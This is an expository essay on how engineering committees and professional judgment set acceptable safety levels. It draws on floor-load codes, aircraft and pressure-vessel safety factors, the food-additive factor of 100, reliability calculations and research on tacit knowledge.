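# Professional and Engineering Judgment as the Source of Acceptable Safety Levels

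## What it means to let a profession decide how safe is safe enough

In the study of risk, professional judgment means letting trained practitioners decide what is safe enough, using their experience and the rules of their profession. Structural engineers do this when they decide how strong a floor must be, and elevator engineers when they decide how strong a rope must be. They write a rule that experience supports, and builders follow it. They seldom begin by asking what chance of death the public will accept, and some risk remains that nobody has quantified.

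### The floor of a living room

*Section R301—Design criteria* of Washington State's administrative code, in the version that took effect in March 2024, requires living-room floors to carry a "live load" (the weight of people and their belongings) of at least 40 pounds per square foot, and bedroom floors at least 30. A builder follows the rule by using a table, such as those in *Chapter 5 Floors* of the International Code Council's model code for houses, to look up how far a joist may span for a given timber species and joist spacing. He never calculates the chance that the floor will collapse.

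The 40-pound figure is at least a century old. In 1921 Herbert Hoover, then US Secretary of Commerce, appointed a committee of seven to make building codes less expensive to follow and more uniform. The committee included two architects, a professor of civil engineering, New York City's superintendent of buildings and a timber specialist from the Forest Service, and its chairman was an engineer with the fire insurers' national board. They compared the codes of 109 cities and found that the minimum load for a house floor ranged from 25 to 100 pounds per square foot, with an average of 53.2. Three codes set no minimum.

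In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Recommended Minimum Requirements for Small Dwelling Construction* (1923), the committee proposed 40 pounds for wooden floors. It justified the figure in one sentence, saying its members believed that 40 would be "ample" if builders also kept to its limits on timber stress, and that a floor built this way would be stiff enough to keep the plaster from cracking.

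The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Minimum Live Loads Allowable for Use in Design of Buildings* (1925) reported that investigators had found pianos weighing up to 55 pounds per square foot of floor beneath them, but well under 40 when averaged over the room. The furniture of a typical hotel bedroom came to about 4 pounds per square foot. Experienced architects and builders said that furniture in homes would seldom exceed half the design load, but that a crowd averaging 40 pounds per square foot was quite probable. So the committee was designing for a crowded room, and the spare strength of the timber had to carry anything heavier.

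The committee's reasoning about public rooms shows even more plainly where it moved from measurement to judgment. Several investigators had packed people together until they weighed at least 140 pounds per square foot. In an experiment in Iowa, students crowded onto a balcony weighed 116. The heaviest ordinary crowd in the elevators at Grand Central Terminal in New York weighed about 100. The committee chose 100 because it considered the denser crowds unlikely under ordinary conditions. It did not say how unlikely they were, or how unlikely they would have to be before a designer could ignore them.

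Cost was also a factor in the decision. Lowering the requirement from the average of 53.2 pounds to 40 let a joist of a given size span about 10 percent further, and Hoover expected the 1925 recommendations to save Americans millions of dollars a year. The committee sent a draft to more than 500 architects, engineers and officials, and about 125 replied. It had no legal power, so each city could adopt the figures or ignore them. The committee gave no probability of collapse, so a city council that adopted the figures voted for 40 pounds without voting on such a probability.

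### Hazard, risk and the rules that practitioners write

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft technical standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A heavy crowd on a floor is a hazard, and the risk depends on how likely the joists are to give way and how badly people would be hurt if they did.

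Engineers often reduce the two parts of risk to one figure by multiplying them:

risk = probability × consequences

Suppose one kind of accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing one person, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 100. Each comes to 0.001 expected deaths a year, but that figure hides a difference many people care about. Vrouwenvelder, Holicky and colleagues (2001), in *Risk Assessment and Risk Communication in Civil Engineering*, compare the collapse of Ronan Point, a British tower block, with deaths on the road. The collapse killed five people in 1968, was in the news for days, and led to changes in building codes. Traffic accidents killed 1,000 or more people a year in Britain, but a crash that killed five usually made only the local news.

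A design code is a set of rules that a design must satisfy, usually written by a committee of practitioners. Some codes draw on consensus standards, which committees adopt under rules for balancing interests, voting and handling objections. A later American standard on building loads, from the National Bureau of Standards, lists most of its committee members by the organization each one represented, among them building officials, real-estate boards and federal bureaus. ISO and IEC publish a guide only if at least 75 percent of the national bodies that vote approve it. Hoover's committee worked more loosely. He picked individuals for their professional standing and told them to consult widely. He expected their conclusions to be "the opinions of the whole construction industry itself", a phrase that leaves out the people who would use the buildings.

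### Why acceptability belongs to a choice

The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context, in light of society's current values. It rejects the everyday use of "safe" to mean the absence of danger, and it treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms.

The decision researcher Baruch Fischhoff (1994) argues in *Acceptable Risk* that people choose among courses of action and take on the risks that come with them, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. Someone who drives home accepts the danger of the drive because of where it leads. The same driver may take on more danger to pass a slow car, or put off the trip until well after the bars have closed if waiting is little trouble. No single level of risk describes what this person accepts, though the definition above makes acceptability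 sound like a property of a level of risk. On Fischhoff's view, acceptable risk is the risk that comes with the option chosen once its benefits, costs and alternatives are considered.

A risk can therefore stop being acceptable even though it has not grown. If a cheaper timber or a better joist became available, a stronger floor might cost no more than the present one, and the old margin would be hard to defend. The ISO/IEC guide calls for standards committees to review the tolerable level as technology and knowledge make improvements affordable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reserves "tolerable" for much the same idea, a risk that people accept until a better tradeoff is available.

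Fischhoff acknowledges that a fixed number for acceptable risk would make many people's work easier. Designers would have a clear target. Regulators could settle the argument about values once and leave technical staff to check compliance. The US Environmental Protection Agency looked for such a number after a court case over vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical. It surveyed the risks that Americans face and the limits that various institutions had set, and reported in 1988 that it could not identify a fixed level that was acceptable in all cases.

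Fischhoff shows that a fixed level of acceptable risk ignores what people get in return for bearing it. Suppose a regulator caps the risk from a factory's emissions at one death in a million for a person who lives at the boundary for 70 years. The same cap applies to a middle-aged employee who moved there for the cheap housing and short commute and to a child whose parents could not afford to leave when the factory arrived, though the child may get nothing in return.

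The argument against one number for every technology does not rule out a number for one class of cases with much the same benefits and alternatives. The 40-pound floor is roughly that kind of rule. Hoover's committee itself varied the figure with the circumstances, allowing 30 pounds for floors of solid or ribbed slab, which are stiffer and spread the load more widely.

### Three ways of deciding

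If acceptability depends on a choice, somebody needs a method for choosing. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein, Slovic, Derby and Keeney (1980) sorted the available methods into three groups in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They developed it into a book, *Acceptable Risk*, in 1981.

In their scheme, professional judgment leaves technical experts to devise the solution. "Bootstrapping" uses historical precedents to guide new decisions, for example by holding a new technology to the risks that people already live with from old ones. Formal analysis models the decision using an explicit theory and calculates the best option, as cost-benefit analysis does.

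Real decisions mix the three. Hoover's committee consulted precedent when it compiled 109 city codes, and it did a little arithmetic about cost. But the members had no formula for deriving 40 pounds from codes, piano weights and timber prices. This is a case of professional judgment because they weighed those factors themselves.

Fischhoff and colleagues list five difficulties that any method must face: how to define the problem, how to establish the facts, whose values to apply, how people will behave, and how far to trust the decision process itself. Hoover's committee faced all five, mostly without separating them. It defined the problem as preserving safety while saving material. It started with few facts because little had been published about the loads that real floors carry. It made a value judgment when it traded some strength for cheaper houses. It also predicted how people would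 behave. Some owners of factories and warehouses had overloaded their floors by 300 or 400 percent, so the committee asked for posted load limits and regular inspections there, but it assumed that houses would need no further attention once built. To check its work, it mailed out drafts and read the replies.

Engineers draw a similar distinction. Vrouwenvelder and colleagues say that a designer addresses safety explicitly by calculating a risk and comparing it with a target, and implicitly by making a judgment from experience that seems reasonable for that type of structure, without quantifying the risk. They regard the explicit method as more scientific. Fischhoff and colleagues, who scored all three approaches against seven criteria, are less willing to rank them so simply. They conclude that none is an unfailing guide and that each favors particular interests and solutions. They consider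 the choice of method a political act that carries "a distinct message about who should rule and what should matter".

### Four kinds of professional rule

Much of professional judgment comes to the individual engineer as rules that colleagues have already agreed on. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein, Slovic, Derby and Keeney divided these rules into ethical, quality, technical and performance standards, and a house has examples of all four.

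An ethical standard governs the practitioner's conduct. Engineering societies, for instance, commonly require their members to put public safety ahead of a client's wishes. A duty like this matters most where no other rule applies, but it does not set technical requirements such as the thickness of a joist.

Quality standards concern how well people do the work. The U.S. Department of Commerce committee recommended its floor loads only for places that could assure responsible supervision and "good materials and workmanship". A floor designed for the same 40 pounds would have been more dangerous in a town without an inspector. In 1920, about a quarter of American towns with 5,000 or more people had neither an inspector nor a building code.

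A technical standard specifies the construction itself. A joist table, for example, sets how far a joist of a given species and spacing may span, and an inspector can check it with a tape measure. But a table covers only the materials and methods its drafters had in mind. Around 1920, investigators for a US Senate committee heard that local codes often failed to recognize modern construction methods.

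A performance standard sets a required result and lets the designer choose how to achieve it. The Washington Administrative Code, for example, requires a balcony guard rail to withstand a force of 200 pounds at any point along its top, whatever the rail is made of.

Many rules fall between the technical and the performance kind. The first American safety code for elevators, in 1921, required a passenger elevator's ropes to be 6 to 11 times as strong as the static load on them, depending on the car's speed. Engineers call this ratio a safety factor. Designers worked out the number and thickness of the ropes themselves. By 1931, according to Elevator World's *A Brief History of Elevator Wire Ropes, Part Two*, the range had moved to between 7 and 12, and the top speed covered had risen from 900 to 1,600 feet per minute. Both versions gave engineers a definite ratio to meet, but engineers would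 have needed to know much more to work out how often a rope would break.

### Three positions on who should decide

People who argue about such rules tend to hold one of three positions. Some trust experience. They argue that practitioners have seen many structures stand and a few fall, that they know things nobody has written down, and that a rule that has worked for decades reflects evidence a new calculation may miss. Hoover's committee relied on this kind of knowledge when it accepted what experienced builders said about how heavily people furnish their homes.

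Others want the risk stated as a number. They can cite the same committee, whose members complained that the loads in existing codes were "largely matters of tradition". Without a stated chance of collapse, nobody can tell whether a floor is ten times safer or ten times more dangerous than a staircase, or whether the money spent on one would save more lives if spent on the other.

A third group denies that technical knowledge gives experts any special standing to decide what is acceptable. Vrouwenvelder and colleagues, who are engineers themselves, argue that safety levels must be acceptable to society as a whole because engineers decide on its behalf. Fischhoff doubts that professionals can speak for the public from their own impressions. He writes that their contact with the public is too irregular, and their lives too different, for them to know accurately what people want.

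Critics who want a numerical safety target and critics who want the public to have a say often object to the same committees, but they propose different remedies. An engineer could calculate the probability that a floor designed for 40 pounds per square foot will collapse and still not know whether cheaper houses justify that risk, or who should bear it. Fischhoff and colleagues argue that no way of choosing between risky options is value-free, and they warn that searching for an objective method may blind people to the values they have already assumed.

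## How a safety factor fixes a level of risk that nobody states

A safety factor, like the one for elevator ropes in the 1921 code, is a required ratio of strength to expected load. Toxicologists use the same term for the number they divide a tested dose by to set a limit for people. Whoever picks the number helps determine how often ropes will break or doses will cause harm, usually without estimating either.

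### From an expected load to a finished part

In *Factors of Safety*, a post on his NASA blog, Hale (2008) asks what would happen to someone who built a stepladder that could barely hold him and then gained weight over the holidays. An engineer who wants a better ladder starts with the heaviest load it is likely to carry, say a person and tools weighing 250 pounds, and multiplies it by the safety factor. With a factor of 4, the ladder must hold 1,000 pounds, so she looks for rails and rungs that will not break below that load. If the nearest available size breaks at 1,100 pounds, she uses that, and the ladder ends up slightly stronger than required.

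Designers of boilers and pressure tanks apply the same rule starting from the strength of the material. If a steel breaks at a stress of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a factor of 4 limits the stress in service to 13,750, and they make the wall thick enough to stay below that limit.

The level of risk that a safety factor leaves depends heavily on what the engineer means by the expected load. A factor of 1.5 on the heaviest load in years of service may leave more margin than a factor of 3 on an ordinary day's load. Engineers therefore cannot tell which of two fields is safer by comparing the size of their factors.

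### Separate factors for load and strength

A single factor treats all uncertainties alike. An engineer can calculate the weight of a concrete beam quite closely, but has to guess how many people will one day stand on it. Many later codes therefore use several "partial" factors, some on the loads and some on the strength:

strength ÷ strength factor ≥ load × load factor

Suppose a code sets a factor of 1.2 on a beam's own weight, 1.6 on the weight of the people on it and 1.1 on the beam's strength. Two beams each carry a total of 100 units. The first carries 80 of its own weight and 20 of people, so the factored load is 96 plus 32, or 128, and the beam needs a strength of about 141. The second carries 20 of its own weight and 80 of people, so the factored load is 152 and the beam needs a strength of about 167. The second beam has to be stronger because more of its load is hard to predict.

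Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, describe this approach as combining the old safety factor with statistical models of load and strength. The designer still only multiplies and divides by factors. Engineers link those factors to the statistical models by code calibration, which usually means choosing values that make new designs about as reliable as those under the old code.

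### The aircraft factor of 1.5

In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his flying machine to support about five times his own weight and was testing every piece. He thought it could not possibly break in the air.

Later airplanes could not carry so much spare weight. In the 1920s American engineers generally assumed that an airplane was about twice as strong as the heaviest load it would probably meet. Muller and Schmid (1978), in *Factor of Safety*, a history from a US Air Force laboratory, call this assumption an opinion based on limited operating data. No rule kept pilots below half the design load. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled up so sharply in an Air Corps test that the load on the plane reached 7.8 times its weight. Its designers had allowed for 8.5 times, so the plane's strength exceeded the load by 9 percent instead of the assumed 100 percent.

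A series of test flights around 1930 produced much better data, but engineers drew opposite conclusions from it. The pilots flew a PW-9, a fighter built for a load of 12 times its weight, and reached 9 times. Instruments showed loads on the tail of about two-thirds of the design value. The first report on the tests assumed a factor of 2, under which actual loads should have stayed below half the design value, so it recommended designing for higher loads. A second report used the same measurements but assumed a factor of 1.5, which permits loads of two-thirds of the design value, and concluded that existing practice was sound. Muller and Schmid point out that each conclusion followed from the assumed factor, and that the measurements gave neither factor a statistical basis.

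The Air Corps adopted a safety factor of 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and made it a general requirement in March 1934. By then pilots were routinely flying at two-thirds of the design load or more, and the structures were holding. F. R. Shanley, an engineer with the civil aviation authority, favored 1.5 because it allowed pilots to keep flying at relatively high loads. It also imposed no penalty on airplanes already in service. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps's 1936 structural specification, later said the factor originated as "an opinion" of what was representative of service flying. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen (2016), in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, compare the factor to the rules of baseball, which also have no single origin.

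So the engineers did have evidence from real flights. If a fleet's airplanes do not break up in service, engineers can conclude that the safety margin is not grossly too small, but they cannot tell from this whether 1.5 is better than 1.4 or 1.7, or how many airplanes will eventually break up.

The dates don't support the common story that 1.5 came from aluminum. Some engineers looking for a more scientific origin cite an alloy of the 1930s that broke at about 1.5 times the stress at which it began to bend permanently, but the Air Corps was using 1.5 for tails before it began using that alloy. Muller and Schmid add that the aluminum in general use at the time would have given a factor of 1.7.

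Engineers have also disagreed about what the factor is for. In 1939 the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps's engineering center, considered lowering it because newer alloys had a smaller gap between bending and breaking. He dropped the idea after hearing that the factor covered many uncertainties, including metal fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in the thickness of parts. Zipay and colleagues, who worked on structures at NASA, give a narrower account, in which the factor allows for loads above the expected maximum, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance. They say it does not cover errors in stress analysis, among other things. They also say that many aerospace courses leave out the factor's origin and use, so engineers often learn about it from colleagues on the job. US regulations nevertheless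 require a factor of 1.5 for large airliners.

The factor also reflects a decision about weight. Zipay and colleagues estimate that cutting it from 1.5 to 1.4 would save 4 percent of an airplane's structural weight, and cutting it to 1.25 would save 10.5 percent. But the plane would withstand fewer of the rare loads above the expected maximum. One such load, a gust that investigators judged to be well above the plane's design limit, broke up a Boeing 707 near Mount Fuji in 1966.

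NASA commonly uses a safety factor of 1.4 for spacecraft. An Air Force study proposed it for the booster of the X-20, a planned military spaceplane, along with a second factor of 1.1 against permanent bending. NASA programs later accepted 1.4 without the 1.1, though they added other safeguards, such as updating the flight software on launch day to limit the loads. In the early 1990s a group of NASA structural engineers agreed on 1.4 as the minimum for metal structures on both crewed and robotic spacecraft, so the same minimum applies whether a structural failure would kill astronauts or destroy an unoccupied probe. They felt that a lower factor would save too little weight to justify the added risk.

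### The shrinking factor for pressure vessels

In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and injured 117. According to ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the disaster drew attention to the need for boiler laws. The society began work on a code in 1911 and published the first edition in 1915. Its committees limit the stress in a vessel's wall to a fraction of the stress at which the metal breaks. For ordinary pressure vessels, that fraction was one-fifth for many years, then one-quarter, and has been 1/3.5 since 1999.

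Even engineers who use the code have trouble finding out when and why the factor changed. In *ASME SEC VIII Div 1 & 2 Allowable stress criteria history*, a thread on an engineering forum, DK44 asked whether the change from 5 to 4 had come in 1980. Other engineers replied that it had come decades earlier, but they disagreed about how. One traced it to a Second World War ruling that let manufacturers use 4 to save material if they met additional requirements. He said the committee had also drawn on good experience with some boilers of the 1930s, whose owners could use 4 if they had them inspected every year. Another objected that the 1943 edition still limited the stress in several materials to one-fifth of their strength. She attributed the change to a separate 1934 code, written with the American Petroleum Institute, which ASME merged into its own in the early 1950s.

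jharris3, in *1949 Code Allowables*, raised a related puzzle on the same forum. The permitted stress for one common steel was 13,750 pounds per square inch in 1943, 11,000 in 1949 and 13,750 again in 1952. If the steel broke at 55,000, those figures correspond to factors of 4, 5 and 4. A reply explained that the committee had lowered the factor to save steel during the war, restored it afterward and then lowered it again.

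Forum posts are weak evidence for the dates. But if the wartime account is even partly right, a tank wall that was too thin in 1949 would have been thick enough in 1943 and again in 1952. The committee accepted a smaller margin because the steel shortage had raised the cost of a thicker wall.

The reduction from 4 to 3.5 is better documented. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) set out the technical case. The Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000) attributes the decision to half a century of progress in steelmaking, welding, inspection and the understanding of how metals crack. The change raised the permitted stress by about 14 percent wherever breaking strength set the limit, so a designer could make the wall roughly an eighth thinner. On DK44's thread, one engineer also gave a commercial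 reason, writing that American vessels had been much thicker than comparable European ones. Another replied that the European codes required more inspection.

Differences in inspection also explain why the ASME safety factor is 3 for nuclear components and 5 for heating boilers, according to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes. The code requires fewer quality checks on heating boilers, so their designers must use more metal. The larger factor does not by itself mean that the boiler is safer.

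### The hundredfold factor for food chemicals

Toxicologists can rarely test a food additive on people until it harms them, so they test it on animals and apply a safety factor to the result. Arnold Lehman and O. Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration published the usual method in 1954, which divides the highest daily dose that had no observed effect on the animals by 100. If rats showed no effect at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, people could consume 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams a day for a person weighing 70 kilograms.

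In the FDA's *Oral History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (1980), a historian asked Fitzhugh and three retired colleagues how they had picked a safety factor of 100. Fitzhugh said they had compared the doses that were toxic to people with the doses that were safe for animals, and that the figure "just developed over the years". Bert Vos remembered that 100 had seemed so extravagant that nobody could be wrong by more than that. Manufacturers often thought it unreasonable. Geoffrey Woodard suggested that the group may have got the figure first and justified it afterward, and Fitzhugh agreed that this was probably part of it.

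Woodard also described a colleague's list of about 300 chemicals, which gave the dose that killed half the test animals and "some sort of figure in man". On average the two differed by a factor of about 10. The group then multiplied by another 10, which Woodard called a nice round number, to have a safety factor.

This evidence is better than a guess, but it supports only part of the method. If the difference averaged 10, it was more than 10 for some chemicals. The animal figures were lethal doses, whereas the rule deals with small amounts eaten over a lifetime. And Woodard mentioned no measurements to support the second 10.

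*Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) traces how the justification for the factor of 100 later changed. In 1957 an expert committee of two United Nations agencies endorsed 100 as an adequate margin. The committee said it allowed for differences between species, illness among consumers, errors in estimating how much people eat, and the chance that additives might strengthen one another's effects. By the early 1980s toxicologists still used 100 but explained it as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people, with no allowance for combined effects.

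In the early 1990s the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each factor of 10 into two smaller factors, one for how the body absorbs and clears a chemical and one for how sensitive its tissues are. He admitted that his limited data could justify a factor of 10 for only one of the four smaller factors, the one for differences between species in absorbing and clearing chemicals. But he chose values that multiplied to 100, so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

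Some toxicologists reject the complaint that such factors are arbitrary. *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* (2021) calls it a misconception and argues that a sensible person accepts as much precision as the subject allows. This is a fair defense of using a round number when the data are rough, but a consumer cannot learn from it how much protection the number provides.

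The World Health Organization defines an acceptable daily intake as one that appears to be without "appreciable risk" over a lifetime. Martin and colleagues report that nobody has set a binding number for that phrase, though specialists generally have in mind an added risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. They conclude that nobody can say whether limits based on the safety factor of 100 keep the risk that low. One reason is that a dose with no observed effect may still have an effect. A study with few animals can miss a harm that a larger one would find, and in some cases a supposed no-effect dose has corresponded to an effect as large as 25 percent. The less sensitive study leads to a higher permitted dose, even though the regulator divides by 100 in both cases.

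### The same factor with different risks

A small calculation shows how much the risk can change while the safety factor stays the same. Suppose a builder hangs loads from steel rods. The average rod breaks at 200 units and the average load is 100, so the safety factor, taken as the ratio of these averages, is 2. Some rods are weaker than average and some loads are heavier. A rod breaks when its load is greater than its strength.

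Engineers describe the spread of each quantity by its standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. They combine the spreads of strength and load with the gap between the averages in a reliability index:

reliability index = (average strength − average load) ÷ √(standard deviation of strength² + standard deviation of load²)

The formula assumes that a weak rod is no more likely than a strong one to carry a heavy load. The index is the distance between average strength and average load, measured in standard deviations of their difference, so a higher index means a lower chance of failure.

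Suppose the standard deviations are both 20. The square root of (400 + 400) is 28.3, and 100 divided by 28.3 gives an index of 3.54. If strength and load both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the probability of failure is about 2 in 10,000.

Suppose another builder uses the same rods where the loads are less predictable. The average load is still 100, but its standard deviation is 35. The combined standard deviation rises to 40.3 and the index falls to 2.48, so the probability of failure is about 66 in 10,000. The safety factor is 2 on both sites, but the second builder's rods are more than 30 times as likely to fail.

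A committee that requires a factor of 2 has therefore made a decision about risk, but nobody can read the risk from the number. The committee has accepted 2 failures in 10,000 on the first site and 66 on the second, perhaps without knowing about the difference. To give the second builder the same protection, it would have to raise the average strength to about 243, a factor of 2.43.

A larger safety factor can accompany a higher risk. If average strength is 250 and average load is 100, the factor is 2.5. With standard deviations of 30 for strength and 50 for load, the index is only 2.57, and about 50 rods in 10,000 will fail. That is about 25 times the risk at the first site, where the factor was 2.

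Better materials have the opposite effect. If a steelmaker halves the variation in the first builder's rods, from 20 to 10, the index rises to 4.47 and the probability of failure drops to about 4 in a million. The builder could then use weaker rods, with an average strength of 179, and return to the original risk of 2 in 10,000. ASME made a similar argument for lowering its factor from 4 to 3.5, saying that steel and welds had become more dependable, so designers could use less metal. But the two factors alone are not enough to determine whether the risk fell, stayed the same or rose.

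For aircraft, Zipay and colleagues offer a simplified calculation that shows how much the risk depends on the choice of expected load. They assume that loads follow a normal distribution and that every airframe breaks at exactly 1.5 times the expected maximum. If loads vary around zero and engineers set that maximum at 2 standard deviations, the airframe breaks at 3 standard deviations, and about 1 load in 740 exceeds its strength. If they set it at 3, the airframe breaks at 4.5, and about 1 load in 290,000 does. Both designs have a safety factor of 1.5, but the risk is about 400 times higher in the first. Lowering the factor to 1.4 would nearly double the risk in the first design and roughly quadruple it in the second.

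The accuracy of these probabilities depends on the distributions used to calculate them. Failures happen at the far ends of the curves, where engineers have the fewest measurements. Vrouwenvelder and colleagues note that engineers often regard calculated failure probabilities as "notional" because they are unsure of both the distributions and the exact conditions under which a structure fails. These probabilities often differ from the failure rates of real structures.

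The index also leaves out mistakes that neither standard deviation describes, such as a misdrilled hole or a missing part. Zipay and colleagues say that engineers should not count on the safety factor to make up for these either, and they consider it luck if the spare strength saves a badly built airplane.

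## The case for experience: what engineers know and cannot write down

Engineers often learn about the aircraft safety factor of 1.5 from colleagues, which critics of professional judgment can cite as a weakness. Defenders reply that engineers learn much of what keeps structures standing this way, by working with people who already know it, and that no manual could replace that experience.

### Knowing more than one can tell

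Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, gave this kind of knowledge its usual name, tacit knowledge. People use it but have not written it down, and perhaps cannot. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

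Polanyi explained this by distinguishing focal from subsidiary awareness. A carpenter driving a nail attends to the nail (focal awareness) and relies on the feel of the hammer in her palm (subsidiary awareness). If she starts thinking about her palm, she will probably miss. An engineer who looks at a drawing and senses that a column is too slender may be relying in the same way on the proportions of other columns she has seen. On Polanyi's account, she cannot rely on those proportions and examine them at the same time. But he accepted that people can describe a thing once they attend to it directly, so she may be able to describe some of them afterward.

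Donald Schön, who taught at MIT, applied the idea to the professions in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). He objected to the view of professionals as people who apply science to problems already defined. In one of his cases, an architecture student could not fit a school onto an awkward slope. Her teacher sketched an arrangement, saw its consequences, and redefined the problem as he drew. Schön called this "reflection-in-action". An engineer does something similar when the soil under a foundation turns out softer than the test borings indicated and she has to decide that afternoon whether the design still works.

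### What engineers' knowledge consists of

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer at Stanford who became a historian of his field, argued in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) that technology is "an autonomous body of knowledge", distinct from science. Schmidt (2014), who introduced the book to structural engineers, presents its six categories. For an airplane they look roughly like this:

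- **Fundamental design concepts:** how a wing produces lift, and the usual arrangement of wings and tail.
- **Criteria and specifications:** the numbers that stand for a general goal, such as the load a wing must bear.
- **Theoretical tools:** formulas for lift, stress and vibration.
- **Quantitative data:** the measured strength of an alloy.
- **Practical considerations:** lessons from the shop and from service, such as leaving room for a mechanic's wrench.
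- **Design instrumentalities:** ways of going about the work, including the judgment to choose among options.

Engineers can write down most of the knowledge in the first four of Vincenti's categories. The case for experience rests mainly on practical considerations and on the judgment Vincenti included among the design instrumentalities. Even there, know-how is not always tacit. *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (2025) extends Vincenti's scheme and argues that design methods are, at their core, explicit "how-to" knowledge of procedures.

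Experience also matters to how engineers use theory. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes how research engineers run experiments to find out how well a theory will work in design. A simplified formula may be good enough for one kind of wing and badly wrong for another, and a designer needs to know where it stops working.

Vincenti also distinguished normal design from radical design. In normal design, engineers know from the start how the device works and how its parts usually fit together. In radical design they lack some of that knowledge, as the first builders of jet engines did. They cannot presume that the result will work, and it may fail in a way that no earlier design did. Most engineering is normal design, where experience has the best claim to authority because new designs resemble proven ones. A new living-room floor,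 for example, resembles thousands that have already held a crowd.

In *The Mind's Eye*, the historian Eugene Ferguson (1977) added that much of this knowledge is visual. He thought that designers had settled the shape and dimensions of many everyday objects by thinking in pictures, and that people too readily credited science for everything in a machine. In *How Engineers Lose Touch*, published in Invention & Technology, he recalled that until the 1960s American engineering students drew and redrew machines, tested materials and visited foundries and power plants to develop a "feel" for how things behave. He feared that students who relied on computer models instead would make disastrous mistakes. Ferguson's history shows that engineers have long thought visually, but it does not show that such training makes designs safer, because it does not compare the failures of engineers who had the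 training with those of engineers who did not.

### Copying a laser from written accounts

Better evidence comes from people who tried to manage without the experience. In 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when nobody else had got much beyond half that. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

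The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser. In the summer of 1971 he identified seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, by asking each for the names of others. He then sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no more. He interviewed staff at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

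Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Twice, scientists told Collins that they had failed to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device. Another British group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed. They could not explain why, and they gave up.

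The successful builders did not fully understand what made their own lasers work. People had thought one property of the transformer insignificant, and a scientist at the original laboratory realized only from past experience that another group's laser depended on it. Builders could also overstate the precision a laser needed. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed precise machining, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. A third laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

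The banister rail example bears directly on safety margins. A machining tolerance limits how far a part may depart from its design, and people inferred a much tighter tolerance from the written instructions than the laser needed. Engineers can learn from experience that a margin is wastefully large, as well as that it is too small.

But scientists had withheld some of the missing knowledge. The laboratories were competing, and Collins found that some answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything. One scientist said he had told the truth, "but not the whole truth". The early articles were mainly meant to establish who had built the laser first. Collins also acknowledged that he had chosen a field unusually well suited to his argument, because it was new and its practitioners had not absorbed the relevant skills as students. A laser builder also finds out quickly whether the device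 works, whereas the designer of a floor may wait decades for a crowd large enough to test it.

Collins (2001) reported in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that Western scientists did not manage to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire until 1999, some 20 years after the Russians had made them. He attributed at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that was missing from the published results.

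### Judgment in the weapons laboratories

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995; reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996), MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for the same kind of knowledge in a field where mistakes would matter far more. They interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, asking only about unclassified matters and concentrating on how designers worked.

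The designers had some of the world's fastest computers and programs based on well-established physics, but they told the interviewers that even the best programs left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction of a weapon's explosive energy "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the test result. They used "judgment" to mean experienced people's sense of which parts of a program to trust and whether aging or a change in production would matter. One designer had tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook but found the knowledge "too dynamic".

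One interviewee said a new designer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful, and another said full training might take ten. By one estimate, the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. Senior designers reviewed the work of junior ones, and every design went through extensive peer review before production. Designers therefore held this judgment as a group, and newcomers acquired it much as apprentices would.

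The history of the first atomic bomb supports the same conclusion without relying on what designers said about themselves decades later. The scientists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942 understood the basic physics and made room for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimentalists, and their assistants and secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000. Part of the growth came from work that the planners had meant to have done elsewhere, but much of it came from practical problems that had looked simple on paper.

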